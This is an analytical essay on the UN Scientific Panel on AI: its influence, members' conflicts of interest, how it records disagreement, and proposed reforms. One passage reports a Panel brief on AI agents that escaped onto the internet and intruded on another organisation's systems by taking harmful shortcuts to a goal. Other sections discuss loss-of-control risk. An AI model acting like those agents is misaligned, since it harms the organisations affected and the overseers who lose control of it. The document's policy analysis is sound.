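Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the meeting as a whole drew on the Panel's preliminary report. Viola praised the Panel's findings in his speech, and another speaker cited its conclusions, according to a United Nations transcript. The evidence that any finding shaped the Co-Chairs' summary is much weaker. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation, and does not mention the Panel's findings.

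One theme of the summary does closely match the Panel's report. According to CADE, the summary stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. The Panel had found that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence the technology's development, as well as unequal access. But the Group of 77 had been asking to help shape AI governance since before the Panel had members, so the co-chairs could have taken the point from delegates' speeches.

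A finding that few governments had already been promoting would be better evidence of the Panel's influence if it appeared in the summary. One such finding is that reliable methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. None of the themes on CADE's list concerns the pace of AI progress or the danger of losing control. Judging by that list, the summary seems to have given most prominence to what governments had put first in the consultation. The reason may simply be that two diplomats were summarising two days of speeches, most of which delegates had prepared in their capitals.

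### Why Washington and Beijing did not unite

Hai's theory predicts that large producers of a shared risk will jointly stress how much is unknown while the science is uncertain. In AI, the leading producers are the United States and China. According to the Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If Hai's prediction holds for AI, the two countries would have worked together to keep the Panel weak, while countries without frontier developers would have tried to strengthen it.

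In February, China backed the Panel and voted for its members, while the United States called the vote and opposed them. This is weak evidence against the prediction.

Hai studied objections to particular sentences, and in February there was no text to object to. A government can support a scientific body and still try to weaken what it writes, as Saudi Arabia has done for years at the IPCC. China also risked very little by supporting the Panel, which is not allowed to study military AI or tell governments what to do, and whose reports are not binding. Its support pleased the developing countries it had worked with on the Global Digital Compact. According to Chatham House, China had promoted strict sovereignty and non-interference in those talks, so it may want a UN forum for AI partly because it expects such a forum to respect these principles.

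The United States and China are both leading producers, but their positions also differ. The United States has five times China's share of that computing power, so it has more to lose from international limits. China is a few months behind and could gain from rules that slowed the United States. The two countries also tended to take opposite sides in Hai's climate data, where countries' UN voting records explained such splits much better than their emissions did.

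Countries' usual voting patterns at the UN do not explain the February result either. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia rather than with the US, and Canada, Israel and South Korea were among the countries that joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel. The US administration's change of policy towards international bodies explains its isolation in the vote better than any theory about large producers.

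The August consensus supports Hai's argument slightly better. The United States and China both accepted a panel that could not discuss military AI or recommend policies, limits that wary rivals might like. But almost every other government accepted these limits too, so the agreement does not show that the two leading countries had a special interest in a weak panel.

A better test could come in New York in May 2027, when the Dialogue's second pair of co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" and delegates will have wording to negotiate. If American and Chinese delegates both try to soften a sentence about losing control of AI while countries without frontier developers defend it, that would support Hai's prediction. If China defends the sentence and the United States opposes it, rivalry is the better explanation. Researchers would need a record of who asked for each change,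 but the resolution does not require anyone to keep one. The United States said in 2025 that no such understandings were necessary, so it may not propose any changes.

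## How AI assessment reports record disagreement, and who influences them

Delegates in New York will probably discuss some wording taken from the two scientific assessments of AI that governments already have. Experts disagree about several of the risks those assessments cover. A government that wants to rely on or dismiss a disputed finding will want to know how many authors agreed with it, what evidence they had and who employs them.

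### Who writes, who comments and who decides

Yoshua Bengio leads both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel, but the two groups of authors worked under different rules.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The chair and a team of more than 30 | The 40 members, with three drafting staff from the UN University |
| Reviewers before publication | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups | None listed; wider consultation with outside experts was to follow |
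| Last word | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible | The Panel |
| Disagreement | Authors should explain where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |

The rule on disagreement in the first column comes from the UK government's summary of the report's procedures.

Companies take part in both reports. Bengio and colleagues list 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but none of the writers names an AI developer as their employer. The UN Panel lists no company reviewers, but several of its members, who are also its authors, work for companies.

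Some contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree with one another in public. Kapoor and Bommasani, who expect slow-moving institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, were in the writing group. Their co-author Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who worry much more about catastrophe. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual. The list of contributors is evidence that the writers heard several views, but it does not show which contributors agreed with which statements.

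The UN Panel called its text a "broad consensus" and added a disclaimer that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The disclaimer also describes the members' agreement as broad "but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". At the launch on 1 July, co-chair Maria Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. These descriptions conflict, because Ressa's implies that all 40 members accept every finding and some would go further, while the disclaimer means that a finding may have several unnamed opponents.

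Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the text moved towards the centre. This protects readers from one member's alarm or complacency, but it would also hide the views of a dozen members who thought a danger much greater or much smaller than the text implies. The members had little time to do better. They first met in March, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half, less than half the time the IPCC normally allows for reviews alone.

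### Loss of control in both reports

Bengio and colleagues gave loss of control about eight pages, while the UN Panel covered it in a few passages across its report. Delegates can quote Bengio and colleagues on the limits of existing AI systems to downplay the risk, or the Panel on the limits of existing oversight to emphasise it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used no confidence scale, and its wording varies. It writes in its summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in its findings on governance that they "remain underdeveloped", which suggests that some exist. The only source it cites for the second version is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper whose four authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Corrigibility* can explain why control is difficult, but it is too old to show which methods were available in 2026. The claim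 is probably sound, since even Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in 2025 that nobody had solved alignment, but a hostile delegation could easily attack the weak reference.

In July the Panel did not report how far experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI, although it reported disagreement about AI's economic effects well. The forecasts it gave ranged from productivity gains of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In a footnote on one large survey, it added that most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than whether AI would advance.

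The Panel came closer to this in September, in its first thematic brief, which covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents had got onto the internet and intruded on another organisation's systems. According to the Panel, some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and no reliable estimate exists (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). This fits the surveys, but the quoted passage does not give the reasons for the disagreement, which the procedures of the International AI Safety Report would require.

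### Help with biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues reported that companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. They did not report that the models did help, and a careful company might add safeguards on a weak suspicion.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "studies show" AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but it cited no studies at that point. In the same sentence it called the actual extent of the risk poorly understood, so delegations that disagree about the risk could each quote half of the sentence. The panel also placed the subject in its list of evidence gaps.

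The UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the full text in English and French, and the summary in all six official UN languages. The summary includes biotechnology among the fields in which novices may misuse AI, but omits the caveat about the gap in the evidence. Delegates who read the summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore see the warning without that caveat.

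The two assessments are also less independent than they look. Besides Bengio, two UN Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The Panel cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the dependence of safety on developers' goodwill, and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. A delegate who cites both assessments as agreeing on those points is therefore relying on one source.

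### Smoothed disagreement, company evidence and catastrophe

A week after the UN report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that a body with a mandate to document disagreement had smoothed it over. They are right about loss of control, but the passages on the economy clearly do record disagreement. They also overstated the disclaimer by quoting it as "no member endorses every point", when the original wording allows for members who do.

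Critics also complain that the Panel warns against companies testing their own products but relies on evidence from those companies and from organisations close to them. The Panel has few alternatives, because its job is to summarise existing research and, by its own figures, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. One of the critics' examples, the doubling time for software tasks, is also weak because that figure comes from METR, which tests models but does not sell them.

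Some claims about companies' models are easy for outsiders to check. The Panel reports that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and OpenBSD's maintainers can tell whether the flaw was there. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders have no such way to check the figure that AI writes 75% of developers' new code, which the Panel qualified only with the word "reportedly". It was more careful with user numbers, noting that they come from the companies and that no provider publishes a comparable total. The Panel could meet most of this complaint by stating who produced each important figure and whether anyone had repeated the measurement.

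Tucker and colleagues also think the Panel gives catastrophic risk prominence without explaining why, and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. The report's contents do not support the second criticism. Only one of its eight sections on the evidence deals mainly with AI agents and the risk of losing control of them. Others cover unequal access, neglected languages, disinformation and human rights, and the Panel describes sexualised deepfakes of children and deaths linked to chatbots in some detail.

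The Panel's failure to explain how it chose or ranked its subjects is harder to defend. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as likely topics for thematic briefs, but its first brief was about loss of control. The Panel had said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and the incident was recent and serious. But Bengio, its co-chair, has been warning about loss of control for years. Without a stated method, outsiders cannot tell whether the topic came first because of the incident or because of him.

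### Blaming the machine or the company

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or people. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio fears that governments will repeat the Panel's omission in their policies and overlook the companies that build the systems.

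Definitions can decide what a rule covers, as they did in the talks on autonomous weapons, and the wording of the Panel's definition is fair to criticise. But it is poor evidence that the Panel meant to excuse companies. Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, well before the Panel existed, and that the EU's AI Act also omits the phrase. The Act still places duties on companies that provide AI, in other articles. The Panel also wrote that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, a sentence that Salvaggio calls sensible.

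Salvaggio also argues that warnings about extinction act as free advertising for the companies' products. That may be true, but the warnings also give governments a reason to restrict those products, so they could raise or lower a company's profits.

In October, Tucker and colleagues made a related complaint about the brief on the Hugging Face incident. They argue that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, since harmful shortcuts were the logical result of a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They call this corporate misbehaviour and say that liability is the tried and tested response. They also object to wording that suggests motives, such as the Panel's statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. The Panel had explained in the brief that such words were shorthand and that the behaviour followed from "deliberate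 corporate choices".

The critics and the Panel disagree about the remedy but hardly about what happened. When an AI system reaches its goal by a route its developers did not want, researchers usually call it misaligned, and a company can be negligent in running such a system. "Misalignment" suggests joint research and testing, while "misconduct" suggests lawsuits in national courts, which would leave less to negotiate internationally. According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel discussed liability but saw difficulties in proving causation and defining reasonable care, and noted that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. That last difficulty is serious for anyone relying on liability, because a court cannot recover more than a company and its insurers have.

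### Members' employers and the Panel's donors

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for American technology companies, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. None of the 40 lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Company researchers know how firms build and test their systems, which many academics do not. Four people cannot outvote the other 36, but if contested findings need broad agreement, a few determined objectors can do a lot to soften the wording. The Panel has not explained how it settles contested findings.

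The four come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so they do not count as American under the limit of two members per nationality. Another six members, two of them American, work at universities in the United States. At least a quarter of the Panel therefore works mainly for American institutions, which gives developing countries a reason to consider members' employers as well as their nationalities.

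The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not identify who drafted each part of its report, so readers cannot check whether members influenced references to their employers. One member, Andrei Neznamov, whose appointment Ukraine objected to, is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. The report mentions Sberbank's GigaChat in a passage on open models, and elsewhere it lists AI Journey, a conference Sberbank organises, alongside the AI summits as a place where governments, developers and scientists talk. The choice of examples may be entirely innocent. The passage on open models also names products from Meta and Google, which employ other members, and from DeepSeek and Mistral, which employ none.

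The United Nations' *FAQ* does not promise to publish the interests that members must disclose. The Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on the fortune of eBay's founder. It says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them, but gives no amounts. Tucker and colleagues point out that naming donors is not the same as managing their influence, but add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel.

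*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation (Ahmed, 2026), made the stronger accusation that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

An acknowledged conflict of interest is a good reason to check a person's work, but it does not establish that anyone changed a finding. The link Ahmed alleges between the Panel and OpenAI or Anthropic is also indirect, running through a donor. It would matter most if the donor stood to profit from a company's success, or if a member with such a tie had drafted the passages about that company. The Panel criticised companies for testing themselves and chose an OpenAI incident for its first brief, which is some evidence against favouritism. But someone who funded an AI company out of fear of AI might welcome both, so they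 do not rule out influence.

### Why the Panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, journalists repeatedly asked Bengio and Ressa what governments should do, and both replied that recommending policy was not their role. Bengio said that the Panel's work "would become very politicized" if it made recommendations, and that this would damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa said that avoiding prescriptions made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila" (United Nations transcript).

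The IPCC must also stay neutral on policy, yet governments still fight over its summaries, which complicates Bengio's argument. The UN Panel is probably protected less by neutrality than by the fact that nobody outside it approves its text. The United Nations confirms that it does not approve the text itself, which also answers a question from Tucker and colleagues about whether governments filter the findings.

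An AFP journalist countered that the IPCC had spent years describing the science and "it didn't work". The AI Policy Lab (2025), Tucker and Dignum's research group, had also wanted the Panel to advise policymakers on regulation, whether or not they asked for advice.

In practice, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has mixed evidence with advice. It wrote that the arrival of AI agents "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also said that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate how systems manipulate people as well as what they produce. These statements amount to recommendations. A government that dislikes them can argue that the Panel has exceeded its mandate, and can use that argument against findings that contain no advice.

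### Proposals for better rules

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed two-thirds votes on amendments, which could have given one bloc control of the text. It also suggested that an advisory council could add footnotes to a report. A footnote records an objection without changing the sentence it refers to. The separate views that the test-ban experts attached to their 1959 report are a rough precedent. They clearly recorded what each side believed but did nothing to end the deadlock. For the UN Panel, footnotes by dissenting members would be more useful than footnotes by governments, because readers need to know how many experts disagreed and why.

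Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to grade its confidence in each finding, as the IPCC does. Without the IPCC authors' confidence labels, Hai could not have compared how governments treat certain and uncertain findings. Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to publish records of its deliberations. These would help outsiders, but a member from a country that punishes dissent might speak less freely if the government could read who had said what. Summaries without names would avoid most of that danger.

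The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, has argued for two separate assessments, one under the UN and one by independent scientists. Governments already have something like this. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN Panel. This division avoids duplicated work, and if governments discredit one report they still have the other. But neither can serve as a check on the other while the same person leads both. To provide that check, one of the teams would need a different chair and its own search of the literature.

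Tucker and colleagues compare the conflict-of-interest rules of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. The comparison shows that public declarations are practical, but not that they improve the science.

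Their own article shows the benefit on a small scale. It discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact refutes the argument, and readers can take both into account. Declarations by Panel members would be most useful alongside a list of who drafted each section and a rule that members stand aside when their employer has a stake. The Oxford group proposed a simpler limit of at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. With seven working groups, that limit would rarely constrain a panel with so few company employees.

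Tucker and colleagues also propose funding the Panel from a common pool instead of separate national donations, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular report. The evidence for this is thin. IPSP, another international expert panel, claims in *Partnership and funding* that having many donors lets it work without interference, but a panel seeking money has an incentive to say so. Its budget, which rises from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027, suggests that a handful of governments could afford to support an expert panel. However, countries can hold up a common budget, as they did at the IPCC, whereas separate donors cannot block one another's payments.
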